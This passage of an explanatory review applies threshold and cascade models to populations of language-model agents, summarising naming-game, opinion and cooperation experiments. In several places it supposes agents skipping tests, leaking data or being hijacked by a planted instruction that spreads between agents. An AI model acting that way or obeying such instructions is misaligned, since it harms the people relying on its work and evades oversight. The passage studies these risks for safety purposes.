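further exposures. If this number is above 1, a single agent can set off a *global cascade*, one that reaches a sizeable share of even an enormous network. This is Watts's cascade condition. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014), a tutorial, derives it as a stability condition, with a slope above 1 at the point where nobody is active. It is therefore the same test as for Granovetter's crowd.

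For a network with randomly placed links in which every agent has a threshold of 0.2, the number is 1.7 with an average of two neighbours, 1.3 with five and 0.3 with eight. Global cascades are possible only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8 neighbours. Below that range, there are too few links for activity to spread far. Above it, agents have so many inactive neighbours that a single active one can't tip them. But if half the agents have a threshold of 0.1 and the other half 0.3, the mean is still 0.2, and the number with an average of eight neighbours rises from 0.3 to 2.4. A single agent can then tip a network that no single agent could tip before.

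Watts found that, in general, varied thresholds make a network more vulnerable to global cascades, while variation in the number of neighbours makes it less vulnerable. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, add that extra connections help a cascade when low-threshold agents are plentiful and hinder it when such agents are scarce.

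Even where global cascades are possible, they can be rare, because most starting points may have no link to the large cluster of vulnerable agents. In well-connected networks, a cascade either stays tiny, as most do, or spreads through the network, and the starting shock does not indicate which will happen. In sparse networks with a few very well-connected agents, those agents are much more likely than average to trigger a cascade, but in dense networks they are not. A network may absorb hundreds of small failures and then collapse after one that was no larger, so a long record of contained incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

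Global cascades can also occur where Watts's condition predicts none. Simulations in *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) produced them well inside that region. Two active agents can together activate a shared neighbour that neither could activate alone, which spreads the activity from one vulnerable cluster to another. Harris and Topaz offer a stricter test for shocks that involve several agents. A network withstands any *m* starters if no agent would become active even when the *m* others with the most influence on it all acted at once. Whether a network passes this test depends on its most easily activated agent, as under the weakest-link rule.

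### A simulation with a fixed mean

Almirall, Willmott and Cortés (2026), in *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades*, tested the effect of the distribution's shape directly. They simulated 1,000 firms over 100 periods, each linked to four others on average. At the start, 0.3% of the firms used a new digital technology that was on average very profitable. A firm looked only at the neighbours that were doing better than itself, and adopted the technology once a large enough share of those had it. A run counted as a cascade if at least half the firms adopted and the rise was fast. In each of these set-ups the mean threshold was 0.70:

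| Distribution of thresholds | Runs with a cascade |
|---|---|
| Every firm at 0.70 | 20% |
| 1% of firms with low thresholds, the others slightly above 0.70 | 38% |
| 5% with low thresholds | 86% |
| 10% with low thresholds | 96% |
| Wider spread around 0.70 | 99% |

By comparison, modestly lowering every firm's threshold raised the figure only from 20% to 36%. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 10% mixture had only 50 runs, and a robustness check of the 5% mixture produced cascades in 56% to 58% of runs instead of 86%.

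Almirall and colleagues tuned the model near the point where cascades begin, so that differences between the set-ups would show, and did not fit it to real firms. They also reran the comparison with an equal total change in thresholds for each set-up. With a small change, the results were similar. With a larger one, lowering the mean produced a cascade every time, while the low-threshold minority produced one 74% of the time and the wider spread 63%. So the shape of the distribution matters when the mean is fixed, but changing the shape is not always more effective than moving the mean.

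Whether a run cascaded depended heavily on the positions of the receptive, low-threshold firms. When the low-threshold firms and the first adopters were both placed at random, 51% of runs cascaded. When the low-threshold firms occupied well-connected positions or bridges between groups, every run cascaded.

The result also depends on whom the firms copy. When firms looked at all their neighbours, as in Watts's model, the technology hardly spread and no run produced a cascade. With four neighbours and a threshold of 0.70, a firm adopts only after three neighbours have, which rarely happens when the initial adopters are few and scattered. Firms that looked only at more successful neighbours often had just one or two of them, so one adopter could be enough. When Almirall and colleagues required at least two successful adopters among a firm's neighbours, cascades no longer occurred in these sparse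 networks. Cascades did occur with 20 or 50 neighbours per firm, where firms typically adopted after about 9 or 25 successful neighbours, respectively, had adopted.

### When one contact is enough

In a *simple contagion*, each contact has the same chance of passing something on, regardless of earlier contacts. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* (2018) gives infectious disease as the standard example and contrasts simple contagion with *complex contagion*, where the chance depends on reaching a critical number of exposures. If each contact has a 10% chance of infecting an agent, ten contacts have a 65% chance of infecting it, even if they are weeks apart. But an agent that misbehaves only when three neighbours are doing so at once will never start if it sees only one at a time. A planted instruction that can hijack any agent that reads it would spread as a simple contagion.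 Skipping tests would spread as a complex contagion if each agent did it only when most of its colleagues did.

Extra connections help a disease spread but can block a threshold cascade. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two in networks where each agent has about *k* neighbours. A disease spreads widely if its transmission rate is above 1/*k*, whereas a cascade from a small start needs thresholds below 1/*k*. Harris and Topaz explain that long-range links speed up a disease but may do nothing for behaviour that needs reinforcement, because each link provides only one exposure. An operator who cuts links between agents to contain a planted instruction could therefore make the agents easier to lead by example, since each remaining neighbour is a larger share of what they see.

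Differences between individuals matter in simple contagion too, but they can work in the opposite direction. Epidemiologists usually describe a disease by its reproductive number, the average number of people that one case infects when everyone is susceptible. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith et al., 2005) points out that this average can hide great variation. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, for instance, a few people infected unusually many others.

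The chance that an outbreak takes off is again the solution of a fixed-point equation. Let *q* be the probability that a chain of infections starting from one case dies out. If that case infects *n* people, all *n* of their chains must die out as well, which has probability *qⁿ*. Averaging over the possible values of *n* gives an equation for *q*, and the smallest solution is the right one. Suppose each case infects 1.5 others on average. If all cases are equally infectious and only luck separates them, the equation is

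*q* = e^(−1.5 × (1 − *q*))

and *q* is about 0.42, so the outbreak takes off with a probability of 58%. For uneven transmission, the usual choice is a negative binomial distribution, which has a dispersion parameter *d*. The smaller *d* is, the more a few cases account for most infections. The equation becomes

*q* = (1 + 1.5 × (1 − *q*) / *d*)^(−*d*)

With *d* = 0.1, *q* is about 0.93, and the chance that the outbreak takes off is only 7%.

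Each case infects 1.5 others on average either way, but with uneven transmission 76% of cases infect nobody, compared with 22% when transmission is even. Most chains therefore end before they reach a superspreader. Because the average size across all outbreaks is the same under both patterns, the outbreaks that survive uneven transmission are larger. After several rounds, they are on average about nine times as large as the surviving outbreaks under even transmission. Uneven transmission also protects less well against repeated introductions. After ten separate introductions, the chance that at least one leads to a sustained outbreak is about 50%.

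A dispersion of 0.1 is plausible. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (2020) estimated about that value early in the pandemic, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of infections. Other estimates vary widely, from 0.01 to 0.72 in a review cited by *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* (2023).

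The effect of variation among agents depends on which trait varies. A single outbreak is less likely to take off when agents vary more in how many others they infect, but a cascade is often more likely when they vary more in how easily they follow others.

### Measuring thresholds before the event

A practical objection to threshold models is that, as Granovetter concedes, thresholds are hard to measure with confidence before people act. Afterwards, one can infer them from the order in which people joined, but someone who joined late may simply have heard late rather than had a high threshold. People may also not be reacting to one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which pedestrians all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Likewise, a hundred agents that fail within the same minute may all have received the same bad input, as in a lockstep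 population, without any cascade.

Granovetter describes how David Dozier tried to predict outcomes from records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half. Many of the better predictions were almost exactly right. But nobody could have measured some of the characteristics before the period began, so these were not quite forecasts.

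AI agents should be easier to study than people. A tester can show copies of an agent different numbers of misbehaving colleagues and record how many it takes before the agent joins in. Researchers have already measured tipping points in whole populations of language models. But the results may not carry over to other tasks. Granovetter stresses that a threshold depends on the risks and benefits of a particular situation, so an agent's threshold for skipping tests may be a poor guide to its threshold for leaking data. An agent's memory may also shift its threshold after the test. Such errors matter more when the population is close to a sudden jump in how many join in. In Granovetter's crowd with a mean threshold of 25, misjudging the standard deviation by one point makes no difference when it is 5, but when it is 12, the same error can mean expecting four rioters and getting a hundred.

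## How many committed agents does it take to change what a population of language models does?

A *committed agent* keeps to one choice whatever the others do, and the *critical mass* is the smallest share of committed agents that gets the rest of a population to switch to their choice. Researchers have measured it in both people and language models using versions of the same game, in which two players do well if they make the same choice.

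The human baseline comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants didn't know the size of their group and were rewarded only for matching their partner, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

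In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, only 6% of the other players, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other players switched. Where the share was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them did. One group that switched had only one more confederate than a group that did not.

The figure of 25% depends on how far back people look. Suppose each player uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used, and picks at random after a tie. If a share *C* of the group is committed to the new name, then the share *b* of all choices that go to the new name settles where

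*b* = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*(*b*)

Here *P*(*b*) is the chance that most of 12 random partners used the new name. This is a fixed-point equation, like the one for Granovetter's crowd. With *C* at 20%, it has a solution at *b* = 21%, so almost nobody except the confederates uses the new name. That low solution disappears when *C* reaches about 24%, and the new name takes over. Centola and colleagues put the limit for large populations at 24.3%.

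The critical mass is lower when agents have shorter memories, because a few consecutive meetings with confederates are enough to fill them. The same equation gives about 11% for a memory of three interactions, 17% for five and 31% for 25. The 31% figure agrees with simulations of 10,000 agents in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024). Centola and colleagues therefore warn that 25% is not a universal value.

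### The naming game with language models

Researchers call this kind of exercise a *naming game*. In the simplest theoretical version, each agent keeps a list of names it has heard. A speaker says one name from its list. If the listener already has that name on its list, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it. When agents repeat this in random pairs, the whole population settles on one name without central direction.

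*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) replaced the human players in a coordination game with 24 copies of one language model. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention the population. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on a common letter within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

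To measure the critical mass, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, started every agent with a memory of full agreement on one of them, and added agents committed to the other. The share of committed agents needed to switch a population varied widely between models. One agent in 48 (2%) was enough for the most easily moved Llama 3 population, while Llama 2 needed up to 67%, a majority, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in between. Llama 3.1 populations that began in agreement on one of the letters switched to the other without any committed agents.

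Memory length explains only part of this range. The Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, but a population whose agents followed the majority of the three partners they remembered would still have a critical mass of 11%. No memory length can produce 67%, because agents that follow the majority always switch once more than half the group is committed. The rest must come from a preference for one letter over the other. In each pair, populations starting from scratch usually settled on one letter, the "strong" one, and dislodging it took more committed agents than dislodging the weak one.

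That preference did not appear when Flint Ashery and colleagues tested the agents alone. Over 10,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time and Q 49.2%, a difference statistically indistinguishable from chance. The choices were still balanced after one interaction, but after two the agents chose M 56% of the time because they responded differently to the two letters. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q in only 45% of cases, whereas the two percentages would have been equal if it had treated the letters alike.

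Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. Flint Ashery and colleagues responded in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When asked, the models took the prompt to describe a game with a single partner. The textbook advice for that game is to repeat whatever worked, which would have left different pairs stuck on different letters. Following a script towards agreement also wouldn't explain why a minority could overturn that agreement. These are good arguments against recitation, but they leave open whether training on such literature shaped the models' response rules. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the influence of prior knowledge is hard to test conclusively.

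### Preferences that appear only in groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how large a group has to be before such effects matter, across the full range of sizes. Running thousands of live agents would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them. With two words to choose from and a memory of up to five interactions, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, and simulated agents then chose words with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with live models. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B in separate populations, using eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "short" and "tall".

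Interaction often amplified a preference that the individual agents already had. It could also create a preference or reverse one. GPT-4o agents with empty memories had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in practically all. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", while groups of six or more favoured "gay". The classical naming game with fixed individual preferences produces only amplification, because creating or reversing a preference requires agents whose preferences change with what they remember.

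Models with similar individual preferences can also make different choices in groups. All four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

In a small group, whichever word happens to lead after a few meetings soon fills most agents' memories, so either word can win. In a larger group, these early accidents average out, and the slight bias in how agents respond determines the winner. Above a certain size, every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. That threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". However, large Llama populations never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". A developer who tests twenty agents several times and gets mixed results might therefore get the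 same result every time with twenty thousand.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a group result in the game that differs from what the members would have chosen at the start. They state that this does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values, and they make no claim about which word ought to win. A group that says "gay" where a single agent would have said "straight" has not become more dangerous. The same mechanism might lead a population to a harmful option, but none of the options in this experiment was harmful.

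### Opinions that outlast the agents who spread them

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied opinions instead of arbitrary names. Fifty copies of a model each held one of two opposing views. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' views and stated which view it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to cats and dogs.

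A single formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *m* be the balance of opinion, which runs from −1 when everyone holds the second view to +1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent picks the first view is

½ × (1 + tanh(*β* × (*m* + *h*)))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own leaning. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest while an outside field pulls all of them one way.

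Take *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. Faced with an even split, such an agent picks the first view 69% of the time. If 95% of the others hold the second view, it picks the first only 6% of the time. A population that starts there stays there, with about 94% of its members supporting the view they would individually tend to reject. In general, a population can get stuck in this way if *β* is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

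√(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*)) / *β*

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For *β* = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so agents with a leaning of 0.3 would always return to the view they favour.

Committed agents can push a population from one state to the other. In the example, the formula predicts that 50 ordinary agents who support their favoured view will switch once about 20 agents committed to the other view join them, making up 28% of the total. The population does not switch back when those 20 leave, but about two agents committed to the favoured view, 4% of the total, are enough to restore it. This dependence on past as well as present conditions is called *hysteresis*. Because of it, the critical mass needed to switch a population in one direction is a poor guide to the critical mass needed to switch it back.

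The models behaved much as the formula predicts. De Marzo and colleagues started populations with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side, and the limit on *h* correctly predicted for which pairs of opinions the population would stay there and for which it would recover. Populations could get stuck on the disfavoured side for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. Fewer than ten committed agents per hundred ordinary ones were enough to tip the group in some cases, while no number had a lasting effect in others. With Gemma 3 27B, 35 committed agents permanently moved 50 others from "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification". On renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 committed agents moved the 50 only while the committed agents were present.

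De Marzo and colleagues describe the stuck populations as individually aligned agents in a misaligned state. "Misaligned" here means opposed to the view that the same group reaches from an even start, so the standard is again internal to the group. When the choice is between cats and dogs, neither state is a safety problem. The set-up also favours conformity, because an agent that sees fifty opinions, no arguments and no record of its own earlier view has little besides the majority to go on. Majority-following appeared under all five wordings of the prompt, but changing the wording could move a particular pair of opinions into or out of the range where populations get stuck.

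Models seem to follow the majority more strongly as they improve. Larger models in the same family had a higher *β* than smaller ones on most pairs of opinions. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports a related experiment by De Marzo and other colleagues, in which agents chose between two meaningless options. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement only up to a size of about 30, and groups of GPT-4o agents up to about 80, while groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. The ability that lets many agents coordinate may therefore also make it harder to move them away from a bad choice.

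### Thresholds measured one agent at a time

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured thresholds directly. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast, and recorded the probability that it would accept too. The probability rose in an S-shaped curve as more peers accepted, and they defined the threshold as the number of accepting peers at which it passed 50%.

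The threshold for accepting a claim depended on the claim, its source and the agent. Agents needed three endorsements from experts to accept a plausible temperature, but 9.4 from peers with a reputation for being unreliable. Agents with a credulous persona accepted even implausible forecasts after one endorsement, while those with a hardened persona never accepted any. A statistical model that summed the three effects explained 92% of the variation in thresholds. With a second language model, Mistral-7B, the threshold rose from 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature to 9.9 for an implausible one.

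Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 such agents on a network. For moderately plausible claims, identical set-ups sometimes ended with nearly all agents believing and sometimes with few. As in complex contagion, beliefs spread further when an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of one another, reaching 67% of the population on average, against 43% in random networks with the same number of links. Finally, the researchers raised the share of permanent believers until the whole population agreed, then removed the permanent believers. The belief remained, even for implausible temperatures, which had needed the most pressure to establish.

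The standard persona weakens these results because it told agents that they weigh what their peers think and tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. The instructions therefore already included some threshold. The experiment is better evidence for how claims and sources shift a threshold than for how strongly models follow their peers by default.

### What moves the critical mass

The critical mass depends on the particular alternative on offer, as well as on the model, the agents' memory and the direction of change. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured it for every ordered pair among eight emotion words, using four mostly small models with a memory of three interactions. In populations of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one word could replace another when 3% of the agents were committed to it, while the reverse change took more than 63%. For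 a different pair, the figures were closer, at 21% and 29%. In one case, a word replaced its rival without any committed agents, and no number of them could reverse the change.

A population's stability therefore depends on the alternative it faces, so a single number cannot describe it. *Indirect tipping* also shows that passing through an intermediate word can require fewer committed agents than a direct change, and can sometimes reach a word that no direct change could. However, fewer than 10% of the routes with one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change. Making a third word available could also raise or lower the critical mass, even if no agent promoted it. A safety test that offers agents only two options may miss this.

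In all the naming games so far, any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) uses the response tables for GPT-4o, Llama, Phi and QwQ to simulate 10,000 agents on fixed networks. The table below gives the median critical mass over the word pairs, with committed agents in random positions. The "strong" word is again the one the fully connected population prefers.

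| Model | Overturning the strong word: all connected | Strong word: four neighbours each | Overturning the weak word: all connected | Weak word: four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

For GPT-4o and Phi, and for QwQ's weak words, agents with few neighbours were easier to tip, so a test in which every agent meets every other would overstate how robust they are. For Llama's strong words, agents with few neighbours were harder to tip. Very few committed agents could overturn Llama's weak words, between 1 and 32 out of 10,000 in six of nine pairs.

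The positions of the committed agents affected the critical mass more than the average number of links did. On a network where a few agents had very many connections, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical mass of 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. The ranking was the same for every model. Occasionally the network also changed which word won. GPT-4o populations chose "tall" over "short" in at least 99.5% of runs where every agent was connected to every other, but chose "short" in at least 94.5% of runs where each agent had four neighbours.

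### How far the results carry over

Most of these choices were artificial, such as picking between two equally good letters, where an agent gives up nothing by switching. An agent under pressure to leak data or skip a test has reasons to refuse, and the experiments with meaningful options suggest that such reasons make agents harder to sway. Implausible forecasts needed far more support than plausible ones, and populations that favoured renewable energy returned to that view when the pressure ended. The lowest figures, such as one agent in 48, therefore probably understate how many committed agents it would take to spread behaviour that a model's training opposes. None of these experiments included harmful actions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

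The agents also had short memories, of five interactions or fewer. Deployed agents often keep much longer records, which should raise the critical mass if they give old interactions the same weight as new ones. An agent that attends mainly to its latest messages would still behave as if its memory were short.

The models tested also limit the evidence. Several were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and even the newest commercial one, GPT-5 mini, dates from 2025. Critical masses differed so much between Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 that a figure for one version may not hold for the next. More capable models tended to follow majorities, which suggests that the problem will not disappear as models improve, but this evidence comes from only a few model families.

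The most serious gap in these experiments, for studying the mix of dispositions, is that the ordinary agents in each population all ran on the same model. The number of committed agents varied, but the rest shared one response rule. In threshold models, a few receptive agents can spread a change to more reluctant ones, so the committed share needed to tip a mixed population might be well below the average of the shares needed for each model alone. A mixed population might also resist the change if some of its models are biased against it. Flint Ashery and colleagues named populations of different models as a next step in 2025, and both 2026 naming-game studies by Flint and colleagues still listed them as future work.

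### Reading a group from one agent

An agent's first choice did not reliably predict what its group would do. Agents with no initial preference formed groups with a strong one, agents with a slight preference formed groups that favored the opposite option, and agents with nearly the same preference formed groups that favored different options. Testing a model for bias with one question in an empty context would not have revealed these group preferences.

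Tests of single agents can still help predict what a population will do. Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of whole populations from tables they had filled in by querying one agent at a time, and De Marzo and colleagues did so using two numbers for each model and pair of opinions. Their predictions worked because they measured the agent's response rule across many social situations, rather than its preference in one. With two words and a memory of five interactions, that takes 1,365 situations. A memory of ten would take about 1.4 million, and an agent that reads free text can face far more than anyone could list. Testers would have to sample situations or fit a curve, and either method could miss the rare memory state that moves a large population to the opposite outcome.

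When a population has two stable states, knowing the agents' response rule exactly is not enough to predict the outcome. In the example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, two populations of identical agents can hold opposite views indefinitely because one of them once had 20 committed members. Every agent would give the same answers when tested alone, so a tester could tell the populations apart only by observing the populations themselves.

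## How much selfishness can a cooperating group absorb?

An agent loses nothing by joining the majority in a naming game, but in a social dilemma an agent that cooperates while others defect helps them and leaves itself worse off. A few selfish members may have little effect on a group in such a dilemma, or they may lead everyone else to stop cooperating, depending largely on how the other members respond to them. We assume for now that the mix is fixed, so nobody leaves the group or switches to a response rule with a higher payoff.

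### How people respond to free riders

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, directly measured how people's contributions depend on what others give. In Zurich, 44 students played a public goods game once, in groups of four. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The students filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average the others might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each group, the table of one randomly chosen member determined that member's real contribution, so careless answers could cost money.

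Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another 30% gave nothing, no matter what the others gave, and 14% increased their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then reduced them. Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) argue in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that this small shortfall is enough to explain why contributions usually decline when people play the game repeatedly. They had 140 students fill in the same kind of table and play ten rounds, in groups that changed every round. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. They stayed at 8 tokens in simulations where everyone exactly matched what they expected from the others.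 When every simulated player followed the average table instead, contributions fell almost as they had in the real sessions, although none of these players was a free rider.

The average table was roughly

contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others)

If everyone expects the others to repeat their last contributions, a group that starts at 8 tokens gives 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, and settles at about 1.7. The students' contributions fell more slowly because their expectations adjusted gradually. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders only speed up the decline. Differences between people mattered mainly in the last rounds, when the students' contributions kept falling while those of the identical simulated players levelled off.

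The average rule works so well here because it is linear. If every member's contribution rises linearly with what the others give, and all members see about the same average, the group's next average depends only on the average rule. This no longer holds if members respond to thresholds.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, Houser and Kurzban (2003) tested whether a group's composition predicts its result. They had 84 students play a series of games in changing groups of four, with 50 tokens each per game. After all four players chose an initial contribution, one player at a time saw the group's total and could change their own contribution, until the game stopped at a random point. They classified 63% of the players as conditional cooperators, 20% as free riders and 13% as cooperators, who gave a lot regardless of what others gave. They scored each group by adding 0 for each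 free rider, 1 for each conditional cooperator and 2 for each cooperator.

Each additional point went with about 21 more tokens in the final pot, out of a possible 200. The relationship was similar in later games, which Houser and Kurzban had not used to classify the players. Replacing one conditional cooperator with a free rider therefore reduced the final pot by about a tenth of the maximum, far from a collapse. However, some games stopped after only eight decisions, before cooperation had much time to decline. The free riders also became more responsive to what others gave. In the first seven games they gave about 23 cents more for each extra dollar that the others gave on average, but in the later games they gave 87 cents more.

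### One defector among ten

Suppose a group has nine conditional cooperators and one member who always defects. Each conditional cooperator cooperates in the first round and continues as long as enough of the other nine members cooperated in the previous round. After the first round, each of them has seen eight others cooperate. The result depends on how many they require:

| Number of others who must cooperate | What happens |
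|---|---|
| 5, for all nine conditional cooperators | all nine continue indefinitely |
| 9, for all nine | all nine stop in the second round |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, one player for each number | one more player stops each round, until nobody cooperates in the tenth |

The first and third groups have the same average requirement, 5, but cooperation survives in the first and collapses in the third. In the third group, the defector leads the player who requires nine cooperators to stop cooperating, which leads the player who requires eight to stop, and so on, like Granovetter's riot in reverse. The first group could absorb up to four defectors, but a fifth would end cooperation at once.

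Conditional cooperators also lose more when they all stop contributing than they lose to the free riding. In a public goods game where each player starts with one token and the pot is doubled, one defector lowers each contributor's payoff from 2 tokens to 1.8. If everybody stops contributing, each player ends with 1.

Groups that cooperate at similar rates can also differ in how much their members vary. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a network. The team tested nine models and chose a version of Llama 4, whose cooperation over time was closest to that of people. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between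 individuals. The model's agents cooperated in 29%, with a standard deviation of 7 points. Giving the agents different temperatures did not widen the spread, but a network where some had many more neighbours than others brought it close to the human figure.

If the agents' requirements are as alike as their cooperation rates, a population of copies may resemble the first two groups in the table more than the third. It would keep cooperating up to some number of defectors and then stop all at once. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the agents' response rules differed from people's, so the human results above may not apply to language models.

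### Strategies written by language models

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes at every mixture of cooperative and selfish agents. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy for a game and then translate it into a computer program. In half of the instructions they requested a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and in the other half a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game. Because the programs run without further calls to the model, they could test groups of up to 256 agents.

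They tested three games of 20 rounds each. In every round, each agent either cooperates or defects, and sees how many others cooperated but not which ones. They combined one model's Collective and Selfish programs in every possible proportion for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and ran 200 random draws of each combination. They measured *welfare*, the total payoff of all members, on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible total) to 100% (the highest).

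To see how the programs respond to others, Willis and colleagues also ran each one against all 5,461 possible histories of a four-player game lasting seven rounds. They call the result a behavioural fingerprint. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices, with Collective programs first and Selfish ones second:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
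| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

The same instruction clearly produced different dispositions. In the public goods game, a typical Collective program from Claude or GPT was close to the rule "cooperate if at least one of the three others did", while a typical one from Gemini was closer to "cooperate only if all three did". Gemini's groups were the most robust in that game, although one would expect the stricter rule to make them the most fragile.

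### Why the public goods curve bends

In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, each contributor gives up 1 unit and adds 2 units to the group's total, so welfare in any round equals the share of agents that contribute. If every program always made the same choice, welfare would rise in a straight line with the share of cooperative programs, and only the mean would matter. Any departure from a straight line therefore comes from the programs' response rules.

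Claude's and GPT's groups did well with a Collective majority, but their welfare collapsed when the Collective share fell to around 40%. Groups of only GPT's Selfish programs came close to the lowest possible welfare. Gemini's groups maintained good welfare even when every program was Selfish, largely because many of those programs cooperate in the first round, which prompts the others to keep cooperating.

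Two of GPT's programs, printed by Willis and colleagues as the closest to the centre of their respective sets, show how cooperation can collapse. The Collective program cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the group cooperated in the previous round. The Selfish program starts by defecting, cooperates after two rounds in which at least half of the others cooperated, and defects again in the final round. In a group of 100 made up only of these two programs, 50 Collective copies are enough to get the Selfish copies to cooperate from the third round, and welfare over the whole game is 92.5%. With 49, every program defects from the second round on, and welfare is 2.5%.

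Real groups in the experiment drew on hundreds of different programs, some more lenient, which spreads the fall over a range of mixtures. Claude's central Collective program, for example, still cooperates with 25% probability when almost nobody else does. Gemini's result also shows that the fingerprint is a limited summary. The fingerprint counts every possible history equally, including many that would never occur in play, even though the first move affects everything that follows.

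The experiment used small models at low reasoning effort, and their programs could not communicate or rewrite themselves during a game, so the exact tipping points may not apply to deployed agents. The experiment is stronger evidence that how much selfishness a group can absorb depends on the model, even when users give the same instructions.

### Too little cooperation, and too much

In the collective-risk game, a group avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Everyone then receives 2 units, and members who did not contribute also keep 1 unit of their own. For a group of 64, the rules give these totals for one round:

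| Agents contributing | Total payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 24% |
| 31 | 33 | 0% |
| 32 | 160 | 100% |
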